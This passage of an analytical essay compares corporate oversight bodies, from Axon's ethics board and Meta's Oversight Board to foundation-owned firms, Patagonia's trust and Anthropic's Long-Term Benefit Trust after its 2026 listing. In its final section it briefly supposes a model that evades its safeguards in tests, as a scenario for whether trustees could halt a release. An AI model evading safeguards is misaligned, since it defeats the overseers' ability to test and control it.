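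The episode shows who had influence over Google, though it is weak evidence of how well advice works. Employees with no formal role ended the council in just over a week, presumably because Google could not easily do without them. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained that Google had not explained how it chose the members, so outsiders had to guess what each was there to contribute. She also doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that change so quickly. A council on that schedule could miss an entire three-month dispute over whether to release a model.

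### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and most of the body cameras that American police wear. From about 2018 it consulted an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, which had twelve members by 2022. The board had influence for several years. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members credit it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting a tool that collected data from social media withdrawn. Members saw products Axon was still considering as well as finished ones, and they could tell the public about them.

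In the spring of 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of Taser-armed drones, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The board's operating principles required Axon to consult it first. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

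Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project the same day. Balsamo, in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, quotes Smith as replying that it was "unfortunate" they had left before Axon could address their technical questions. This is about as clear a success as a resignation can have, though the members may not deserve all the credit. The digital rights group EFF (2022), whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine, also thanked the people who had protested on social media. Axon sells mainly to public agencies, so a public scandal was probably more damaging to it than it would be to most companies.

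The nine members won a delay, but they could no longer see what Axon was planning. By April 2023 Axon was again describing armed robots as something to explore in the longer term, and in July it bought a Belgian drone maker. It had still not shipped an armed drone to any customer. Axon replaced the ethics board with a council led by one of its own executives, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". When The Markup checked in September 2023, Axon's website had no reports from the new council and no longer carried the old board's reports.

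The board's earlier victory did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people. Smith calls the trial early field research and argues that the technology has become much more accurate since 2019, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), an Associated Press report. He may be right, but Friedman, who now has to ask as an outsider, wants Axon to publish its evaluations so that others can judge.

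### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which took its first cases in 2020, has more power than either of these councils. It decides whether individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads stay up, and Meta has committed to following its decisions. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. These recommendations are not binding, but Meta promises to respond publicly to each within 60 days, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*.

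The Board also has more protection. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) explains that the company would pick a few initial members, who would help choose the others, and that the Board would then lead the selection of later members. Members serve fixed terms, and Meta cannot take back money it has committed to the trust that funds the Board.

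Some of the Oversight Board's advice has clearly changed what people can post. During the Iranian protests of 2022, Meta was removing posts with a slogan that can mean either "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". The Board argued that protesters meant "down with Khamenei", and Meta began to allow the slogan. Instagram posts containing it then rose by 29% across the same group of accounts, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

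The Board's overall success rate is harder to interpret. According to the same report, Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. But the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, which includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta says it was already following. If the newer figure uses the same method, Meta has completed less than 75%. A percentage also counts a clearer explanation of a rule the same as a change to the whole system.

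Meta has mostly followed its own plans on the largest questions. In January 2025 it ended professional fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Three months later, the Board criticised the changes as hasty, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reports 17 related recommendations.

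Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice before expanding Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to misleading posts, beyond the United States. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, explains that the Board recommended leaving out, or treating with great caution, countries with repressive governments, armed conflicts or major elections ahead, but did not tell Meta to stop. In June 2026 Meta replied that it would follow part of this advice. In September it began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. The Oversight Board (2026) objected the next day. A test is more cautious than a full launch, so the advice may have had some effect, but Meta is still going ahead with the expansion.

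A duty to reply also does not ensure that a company will do what its council asks. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well it protects elections. Four years after that election, the Board (2026) complained that Meta still reported how many accounts it had removed but not whether its efforts worked.

The Board's binding power therefore covers decisions that each affect Meta very little, while Meta keeps the final say on those that affect it more. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by letting a council overturn the model's refusal to answer a particular user, but giving it no power over whether to release the model.

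### Councils at AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic set up advisory councils in 2025. Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, announced in August, consists largely of former senators and senior defence and intelligence officials, and advises on government uses of AI. In October OpenAI named eight experts to a council on well-being that deals mainly with how its products affect users' mental health. Neither council's announced remit covered whether a model is too dangerous to release. Developers also take advice privately, so other advisers may have had more say on catastrophic risk. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board has the formal power to halt a release.

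### Youth boards and regenerative councils

Some companies have young people represent future generations. *Generational Governance* (2026), a report from Griffith University in Australia and Lancaster University in Britain, treats anyone about 30 years younger than a company's leaders as a member of a future generation. The average chief executive is 57, so a member of the future generation would be about 27. A company can put people of this age on its main board or create a youth board, a separate committee that advises the main board.

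The researchers surveyed 3,000 leaders in Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. Respondents thought that their employers already considered future generations but would make better decisions with younger people involved. They expected current leaders to find it hard to give up power. Many respondents may never have seen a youth board, so their opinions are weak evidence that such boards change decisions. The report also cites research in which companies with older chief executives were less likely to have climate policies, which suggests that age matters, although those companies may differ in other ways.

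The researchers find "some absurdity" in guessing what unborn people will want, since our own parents could not have imagined our needs. This is one reason they prefer young adults to the unborn, because young adults can say for themselves what they want. Someone who is 27 in 2026 will be 61 in 2060 and has good reason to care what the world is like then. Young adults also share the unborn's interest in avoiding extinction.

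A disaster in 2110 would hardly affect today's 27-year-olds, but it would devastate many people not yet born. A young employee may also own shares in the company and hope to be promoted by the directors who are asking for advice. Young adults can usefully represent themselves, since most boards have few of them. But to speak for the unborn, they would have to argue for people whose interests differ from their own, as an older proxy would, so their age would be only a modest qualification.

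Regenerative councils do something similar for nature. *Nature in the boardroom*, an article by David Montens of the French business school IÉSEG, describes six Belgian companies that are setting them up with help from an organisation called Corporate Regeneration. A council usually has about ten members. Half are employees, often in charge of sustainability, and half are outsiders with environmental expertise. Montens prefers a range of voices to a single spokesperson, such as the voting director whom the French company Norsys appointed to represent nature. For example, a scientist can supply data on an ecosystem, while people who live beside it know what its decline is like.

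Montens gives no example of a decision that one of these councils changed. The mixed membership helps because employees know where the company does damage and outsiders can say so more freely. But it also weakens the threat of resignation, because a sustainability manager who leaves in protest may lose their job, unlike an outside expert.

### Cover or candour

Critics of advisory councils worry that they make decisions look better without improving them. A company decides what it wants, consults a council and announces the consultation, and outsiders who might have objected assume that somebody has checked the decision. The absent parties could then be worse off than they would be without a council. In the discussion of Google's council, Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University said that ethics boards "at best provide insight and at worst cover", and Sam Gregory of the organisation Witness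 wanted the boards to have authority to refuse projects.

Defenders can reply that advisers are told more because they cannot block anything. Managers may show an unfinished plan to people who can only criticise it. If those people could block it, managers would wait until it was finished, present the favourable evidence and try to fill the council with allies. Axon's board saw products at an early stage, and Google intended to show its council a draft policy.

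These examples give this reply only limited support. Axon's board had no power to stop the drones in schools, and Smith still announced them without consulting it. Meta continues to refer difficult cases to its Oversight Board, whose rulings it has promised to obey, although the Board says it never gets as much access as it would like. A veto over a model's release would test managers' openness much more than a ruling on one post.

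Frank discussion with advisers is most useful when managers are unsure what to do and want to avoid harm. When managers want to launch regardless, someone else has to be able to stop them. If advisers told that person everything they heard, managers might stop confiding in them. A company could instead let advisers keep early plans confidential, but require them to tell whoever can halt the release if they see a risk of irreversible harm to humanity.

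## Trusts and foundations that control a company

A guardian body needs power over the board to overrule managers who want to launch regardless, and in most companies investors hold that power. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had a social mission from the start, but it took tens of millions of dollars from venture capitalists and sold shares to the public in 2015. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) recounts that Etsy's board fired its longtime chief executive in 2017, after investors complained of poor sales growth, and that the company disbanded the team overseeing its mission. By September 2021 the share price had risen more than 2,100% under the new chief executive. Investors had good reason to be pleased with that result, so a founder who wants to protect a company's mission has to keep control away from them in advance.

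### Shares that elect directors but pay nothing

A company can give a guardian body a class of shares that elects directors but has no claim on profits, and sell investors shares that earn profits but carry few or no votes. The guardian body can fill a seat when a director's term ends or the seat falls vacant, and it can remove directors. It gains nothing if the share price rises, so it has no financial reason to favour an early release.

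The guardian body cannot give the directors orders, because directors owe their duties to the company. It can replace them, but not quickly enough to stop a release that is days away. It has the most influence when it first picks directors, long before any particular release.

Who holds a company's voting shares matters as much as what powers the holders have. In the companies Thomas studied, founders, employees and other insiders hold these shares. This frees managers from investors but gives outsiders no protection from managers.

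### A golden share

A golden share has no ordinary vote and no claim on profits, but the company needs its holder's consent to make certain changes. Thomas examined the charters of the two American companies then using the model, the clothing manufacturer Ziel and Creative Action Network, which sells artists' designs in support of causes. It works as follows:

1. Insiders hold the voting shares. Anyone who stops being an insider must sell them back to the company at their nominal value.
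2. Investors hold shares that pay a return but have no ordinary vote. They may still have to approve extraordinary steps, such as a merger.
3. An independent foundation holds the golden share. Its own rules must require it to use the share for the good of society and the environment, and nobody may profit from it.
4. The company must ask the foundation before it sells or liquidates itself, changes its stated public benefit, or gives outsiders votes.

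Nothing on that list concerns a product, so if Ziel's managers started using a toxic dye, the foundation could not object as long as they did not change the charter. Thomas concludes that under this model, managers can be sure that investors cannot divert the company from its mission, but the managers themselves do not have to put the mission first.

An AI developer could add the release of a powerful model to the list. The foundation could then stop a launch directly, which would be much faster than replacing the board. But it would need staff who could judge whether a model was safe, and a foundation set up to consider an occasional sale or charter amendment is unlikely to have them.

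### A foundation with most of the votes

In northern Europe, founders sometimes give their company to a foundation and cannot take it back. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) explains that the foundation's board is expected at least to appoint the company's directors and approve mergers and share issues. It usually also wants to approve the overall strategy and the choice of chief executive.

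A foundation can control a company without owning most of it. Sweden's Wallenberg foundations have more than half the votes in the investment company Investor AB but only 23% of its capital. At the German engineering company Bosch, the charitable foundation owns nearly all the equity but has no votes, and a separate body holds the voting rights.

A foundation with most of the votes can replace directors for reasons that no charter lists, so its power is broader than a golden shareholder's. But it often cannot threaten to sell, because its own charter requires it to keep the company. It also usually gets its income from the company's dividends, so it has less to give away if the company postpones a profitable product. A trust whose shares pay no dividends would not lose income from the delay.

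American law discourages foundations from controlling companies. Since 1969 it has generally limited a private foundation and the people connected to it to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock, and the tax on a larger holding can reach twice the value of the excess. Congress worried that foundations would become absorbed in running businesses and neglect their charitable work.

### The Patagonia Purpose Trust

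Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, considered selling shares to the public but decided it would be a disaster. In a letter published by Patagonia, he argued that even well-meaning public companies face too much pressure for short-term gains. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose” instead of “going public”* (2022) describes how his family instead transferred the whole company to two new bodies in September 2022.

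The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all of Patagonia's voting stock, 2% of the total. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes, received the other 98%, which has no votes. Any profit that Patagonia does not reinvest goes to Holdfast as a dividend, which the company expected to be about $100 million a year.

The trust's purpose is to preserve Patagonia's values and prevent any departure from the founder's intent. It elects and oversees the board. Fast Company Middle East reports that the trust can also remove the chief executive in a case of abuse if the board fails to do so.

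The Chouinard family guides the trust with "a small group of close advisers", according to Kenan Institute's *Is Patagonia’s Yvon Chouinard a Stakeholder Capitalist or an Altruist?* Because the trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, an independent "Protector" can monitor it and enforce its purpose. But the family also sits on Patagonia's board and guides Holdfast's giving. Although the votes and the dividends belong to different bodies, the family influences both bodies, as well as the directors whom the trust is supposed to oversee.

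In a hypothetical case, a coating on Patagonia's jackets pollutes the drinking water near a foreign factory, and replacing it would cost $30 million a year. The factory's neighbours have no seat on the board and no vote in the trust. The trust could elect directors who would replace the coating, and the company's environmental mission would give it a reason to. But Holdfast might then have $30 million a year less for protecting nature, and the family could sincerely believe that a threatened forest needs the money more. Profit can therefore conflict with outsiders' interests even when nobody involved wants to get rich and all the profit goes to a good cause.

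### How foundation-owned companies perform

Most of the research on foundation ownership comes from Denmark, where foundations control many large companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies, then separately with large companies and with family businesses.

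The foundation-owned companies had an estimated 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. They were also less likely to close or be taken over during the study period, although the difference from family businesses was not statistically significant.

The evidence on time horizons is weaker than the study's title suggests. On an index of long-term behaviour from 0 to 1, foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and the others 0.46. Most of the difference comes from cautious finance, such as holding more cash. Foundation-owned companies scored no higher on the employee part of the index. Among large companies, they scored lower on investment, although the data on research spending were poor.

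Managers of foundation-owned companies also left less often than managers elsewhere, but after a year of losses they left about as often as managers of companies in general. Foundations evidently can act when a company loses money, but the study did not examine whether they act when it harms somebody.

Results on profitability are mixed. Thomsen's review describes a study of all Danish foundation-owned companies between 2000 and 2012. Their sales grew by 4.8% a year, compared with 6.7% for other companies. Their return on assets was lower overall, but large foundation-owned companies earned more than other large companies. In Germany, most studies found no reliable difference in return on assets, and share prices tended to rise when a foundation announced that it was reducing its stake.

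Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied an international sample of 296 listed companies. They matched the 97 controlled by foundations with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies' return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher.

### How much selection explains

Founders choose which companies to give to foundations, often when the company is about 30 years old. Companies that failed earlier could not become foundation-owned, which inflates the survival figures for foundation ownership. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the gap persists among older companies. Of the companies that reached 30, 30% of the foundation-owned ones did not survive to 60, compared with 80% of the rest.

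That deals with early failures but not with the founder's choice. Someone who has built a cautious company with little debt may well give it to a foundation, while the owner of a struggling one is more likely to sell it or close it. The company's caution would then explain both why a foundation owns it and why it has lasted. Thomsen and colleagues accept that causation could partly run in this direction.

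Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that few founders could predict profits so far ahead. This is reasonable, but a foundation can hold a company for 44 years only if the company lasts that long, so the average partly reflects which companies survived.

A better test compares companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not. Thomsen reports in his review that he and Johan Kuhn made this comparison and found no significant effect on performance. Such switches are rare, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The evidence supports the claim that foundation-owned companies can be profitable, but not that foundation ownership makes a company more profitable or longer-lived.

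Foundations also paid for some of this research. In a correction, *Corrigendum*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed that nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the work behind the 2018 study. Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's foundations also supported the researchers who wrote the 2025 paper. The unflattering results in Thomsen's review suggest that the funding did not dictate the findings, but replication by researchers with other funding would be valuable.

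### Whether outsiders are any safer

Survival, debt and profit measure a company's health, but not the harm it does to outsiders. A foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg for well over a century, for example, but beer also harms people who never bought it, such as the victims of drunk drivers. None of these studies tests whether foundation-owned brewers do less of this harm than others.

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance come closest to an answer. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, another study by Schröder and Thomsen, found higher ratings at listed foundation-owned companies than at similar companies between 2003 and 2020. An earlier version, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability International Evidence*, found that they scored higher than family businesses but only "no worse" than investor-owned companies. ESG ratings also combine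 many measures, so a company can earn a good one without ever holding back a dangerous product.

Some of the benefits go to people who are already present. In *Foundation owned firms*, Draheim and Franke (2017) found that German foundation-owned companies employ more labour than comparable ones, which helps workers but not the neighbours of a factory. Outsiders benefit from donations. Danish industrial foundations donated 18.1 billion kroner to charitable purposes in 2023, more than half of it for research and innovation, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*. But a grant to a hospital does not make the company's products safer, and the foundation can give more when the company sells more.

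Separating a foundation from its company does not necessarily make it attend to people outside the company either. Hansmann and Thomsen studied "managerial distance", which is greater when, for example, different people sit on the two boards. They used a sample of 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). Companies with greater distance performed better economically, which they explain by arguing that a distant board sees the company much as profit-seeking outside owners would. A board that receives profit figures every quarter and nothing about injuries will probably ask about profit. A guardian body for absent parties would need equally regular reports on failed safety tests and near misses.

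Stability can help outsiders when directors want to be cautious, because no investor can remove the directors for their caution. It can also protect a reckless company from frightened investors. Many industrial foundations exist chiefly to preserve the company, and such a foundation might resist a pause that threatened the company's survival, even if the pause would make everyone else safer.

### What makes control strong

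A guardian body with a suitable purpose still needs the means to pursue it.

| Feature | Strong control | Weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | It elects and can remove a majority of directors | It elects a minority or only suggests names |
| Protection against amendment | Nobody can change its powers or purpose without independent consent | Shareholders or managers can vote its powers away |
| Money and staff | It has secure funds and hires its own experts | Managers set its budget and lend it staff |
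| Information | It sees test results before a decision and can question employees | It sees what managers choose to report |

Appointing a majority of the board achieves little if the guardian body chooses directors who would never delay a launch. On a board of nine, five sympathetic directors can outvote the other four only if all five vote together.

Both the company's charter and the guardian body's own rules need protection against amendment. A golden share protects the company's charter. If the guardian is a Danish foundation, a government agency must approve any change to its charter, so trustees who grow tired of a demanding purpose can't rewrite it on their own.

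Money is the hardest of the four to arrange, because the shares that best remove the profit motive provide no income. A trust that holds only such shares may have to ask the company for its budget, while a foundation funded by dividends has its own income but loses some whenever the company waits. An endowment invested elsewhere would avoid both problems. Ten specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million a year, which a $125 million fund could provide at a 4% return. A leading AI developer could easily afford this, but it would have to pay before the first disagreement, while it still wanted the oversight.

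Information matters most when a launch is close. The Danish agency can demand any information from a foundation and send in an outside auditor or lawyer, but it is not allowed to intervene in business decisions. By contrast, a guardian body with most of the seats and no right to see test results could stop a dangerous release, but it might not learn of the danger until the model was in use.

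## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to give its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a guardian body, both power over the board and access to information. The Trust began as a committee that the company wrote into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to redesign it as a trust.

### The 2023 design

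The Trust is a purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. When Anthropic announced the design in 2023, it said the trustees must ensure that the company responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public benefit. The trustees therefore act for present parties as well as absent ones, and they could not properly ignore what a delay costs investors. Rose's standard for government proxies gives future people as much weight as everyone else combined, but the Trust's purpose does not require this.

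Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and have no claim on its profits. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it pays them only for their time and service.

The trustees' power to elect directors came in stages. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the Trust, the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. It argued that young companies work best when few people have a say, and that checks matter more once a company affects more people. Starting slowly also gave it time to correct mistakes. But this meant the trustees had the least power while the company was choosing its early strategy and investors.

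The trustees also receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. The notice gives them a chance to object but no power to block the action. A separate agreement allows them to request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Information about a failed safety test would seem to be covered, but the trustees have to know enough to ask for it.

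Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The holding period presumably keeps out investors who buy shares only to start a dispute. But the company and its shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for being too lenient about a profitable launch. Morley and colleagues do not name anyone who could sue on behalf of the people such a launch might harm.

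The agreement could be changed in three ways. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" for an untested arrangement, and set the required supermajority to rise as the trustees' power grew.

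### Anthropic's case for the Trust

Anthropic's argument begins with externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who never agreed to the transaction that caused them. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack, for example, had no chance to bargain with the AI company, as its customers and suppliers can. Anthropic expects AI to have unusually large externalities, both good and bad, and thinks laws have not kept up.

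Ordinary company law gives directors little reason to care about these effects, and becoming a public benefit corporation does little more than permit them to. The Trust is meant to give them a reason by making most directors answer to people who do not profit from the company. A director who voted for three more months of testing would then have less to fear from investors.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events and did not expect them to take part in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For instance, they could make sure that the company's leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. Anthropic also argued that safety and profit usually support each other, since safety research on advanced models requires access to those models and money to build them. That is plausible, but the trustees' power matters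 most when the two conflict.

Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. Later in 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and lost the struggle that followed, investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer was good news for investors, but someone worried about a reckless release might have preferred to hear that the Trust could remove a chief executive who insisted on one.

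### Whether the Trust was powerless

The failsafe attracted the most criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that the arrangement might be ineffective by design. Anthropic had not said how large the supermajorities had to be, so outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders could overrule the trustees. Critics also worried that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to do so.

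One participant in the discussion contrasted this problem with governance that looks sound in advance but proves "ineffective in practice". Publishing the thresholds would address only the first problem. Trustees with secure powers might still fail to use them because they lacked information, trusted the founders too much or feared damaging the company.

According to an AI-checked entry on the Longterm Wiki, one of the two ways to amend the Trust's provisions before November 2025 required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trustees' own shares and certain non-voting shares. If that is right, overriding the trustees was possible but difficult. An automated check is weak evidence, though, and the critics were right to complain that outsiders had no good way to judge a safeguard that was supposed to protect them.

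### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that lasted a year. They were:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became the chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend
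- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Sitting trustees now choose new ones. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, which gives the company influence but apparently no veto. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. A trustee who wants another term therefore has to satisfy the other trustees. This is better than having to satisfy investors, but it could still discourage a trustee from being the only one to object to a launch.

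Only Shah remains from the original five trustees. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. By July, Matheny and Christiano had also left, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, had joined. That month the trustees added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

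Cuéllar left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs joined in October, after which the Trust had four trustees and one vacancy. If the trustees decide by majority vote, the four can tie.

Cuéllar's move exposes a gap in the rules on financial independence. A trustee who owns no shares may still hope for a senior job at the company, and so have a reason to avoid antagonizing people there. There is no evidence that such a hope affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. A waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company would reduce this concern.

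The membership has also moved away from AI safety research. Christiano had made a career of it, whereas the four trustees in October 2026 had worked mainly in global health, national security, economics and physics. They still bring relevant experience. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology. But the trustees may depend on others to tell them whether a safety test was any good. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That seems a fair description of its members, although they can hire or consult specialists.

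### Control after the stock-market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus disclosed much more about who controls the company, including five classes of common stock with very different rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
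| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Classes T and F consist of one share each. The founders still at the company decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. While all seven remain, four people can therefore direct more than half the general vote, even if they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company before the listing.

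Under the new structure, thezvi reports, Amazon and Google both receive Class N shares, which have no ordinary vote. Shares they sell to an unaffiliated buyer generally become Class A and gain one vote each, but Class A holders together have only 49.9% of the general vote. Outside investors therefore have much less chance of overpowering the trustees than critics once feared, while the founders have a much greater chance of doing so.

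NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that the Trust can appoint four of the board's seven members and that the founders effectively control the choice of the other three. Anthropic says slightly more cautiously in its prospectus that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors.

The Trust has full control over only three board seats. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, it also nominates a fourth director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee.

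Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors oversee nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder has the power to elect most of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power, and that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the nominating committee. That committee can limit the Trust's control of the board.

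The founders can't fill the fourth seat on their own either, because the Trust nominates the director. One could defend the arrangement as a way to find a director both sides trust, much as Evan and Freeman wanted all the other directors to agree on their "metaphysical director". But such a director is less useful to the trustees than one they chose alone. If founders and trustees disagree about how much risk is acceptable, anyone both accept may well hold a view between theirs.

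After most of the founders have left and their special Class F share has ended, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. This will make it harder for shareholders to replace all the directors they elect at once. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that stage, but thinks that stage will come after the years in which Anthropic expects AI to change the world most. The trustees may therefore gain their greatest power too late to influence the decisions they were appointed to influence.

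### When the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose the trustees learn that a new model has sometimes evaded its safeguards in tests. They want three more months of testing, but the chief executive refuses. Their role includes advising on critical decisions, so they can advise him and the board to wait. They cannot order a halt themselves, and *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* from NDTV Profit points out that they cannot dismiss him directly. They need a majority of the directors to do either.

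Suppose also that the three directors elected by the founders and other shareholders support the release. The result then depends on the four Class T directors.

| Class T directors | Vote on a motion to halt | What the trustees can do |
|---|---|---|
| All four support the halt | Passes 4–3 | They have already won |
| One of the three whom the Trust controls opposes it | Fails 3–4 | Replace that director |
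| The fourth director opposes it | Fails 3–4 | Replace that director only if the nominating committee consents |
| The fourth seat is empty | Fails in a 3–3 tie | Fill the seat only if the nominating committee consents |

The trustees can replace any or all of the three directors they control, so they can deal with one who is disloyal or careless. But if the fourth director sides with management, the trustees on their own can at best lose 4–3. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". His warning is more useful for understanding a dispute like this one than the fact that the Trust elects four of seven directors.

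A 3–3 board vote blocks a model's release if the release requires board approval, but lets it go ahead if managers may release the model unless the board objects. Anthropic could therefore strengthen the trustees' position considerably by requiring board approval for its most dangerous models, even without giving the trustees another seat.

There might also be too little time before the launch to replace a director, because the trustees would have to find somebody whose judgment they trusted, and the new director would have to study the evidence before voting. Appointing three cautious directors in a quiet year would be much easier than replacing one during a fight with management.

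Once four directors supported a halt, however, the chief executive would have no right to ignore them. The board could order him to wait and dismiss him if he refused. The founders would then have to accept the decision, persuade a director to change sides or try to remove the trustees' power.

### How founders and shareholders could dissolve the Trust

NPR reports that dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. It does not list the trustees' consent as a requirement. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, described almost exactly the dispute above to NPR. He said that if the trustees wanted to hold a model back for a couple of months, founders and employees could together "neutralize their control rights".

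If the Class F share carried its usual 50.1% in the shareholder vote on dissolution, the founders could supply the majority themselves, and the vote would add nothing to the requirement that all seven agree. Tallarita and thezvi both describe the founders as needing employees to overrule the Trust, which suggests that the Class F share does not decide this vote alone. If so, dissolution is probably one of the limited matters on which employees' Class E shares vote.

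If ordinary shares alone decided the matter, the founders would need many votes from other shareholders. Each founder holds between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, including some stock options, according to prospectus figures reported in Financial Express. Since Amodei's similar holding was about 2% of the company before the listing, the seven together owned roughly 14%. The employees' special votes could make a large difference, depending on how many there are.

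The way employees receive Class E votes may offer some protection. thezvi reports that the votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes would keep less of any gain from an early launch. But their charities would still benefit from a higher share price, and an employee might sincerely think that money for malaria nets now does more good than three more months of tests.

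Requiring all seven founders to agree is the stronger safeguard because, while four founders can direct the Class F share, a single founder can prevent dissolution. To block it, the trustees would need only one ally among the people who helped create the Trust and know the technology well. That is much better than depending on the goodwill of investors who joined later.

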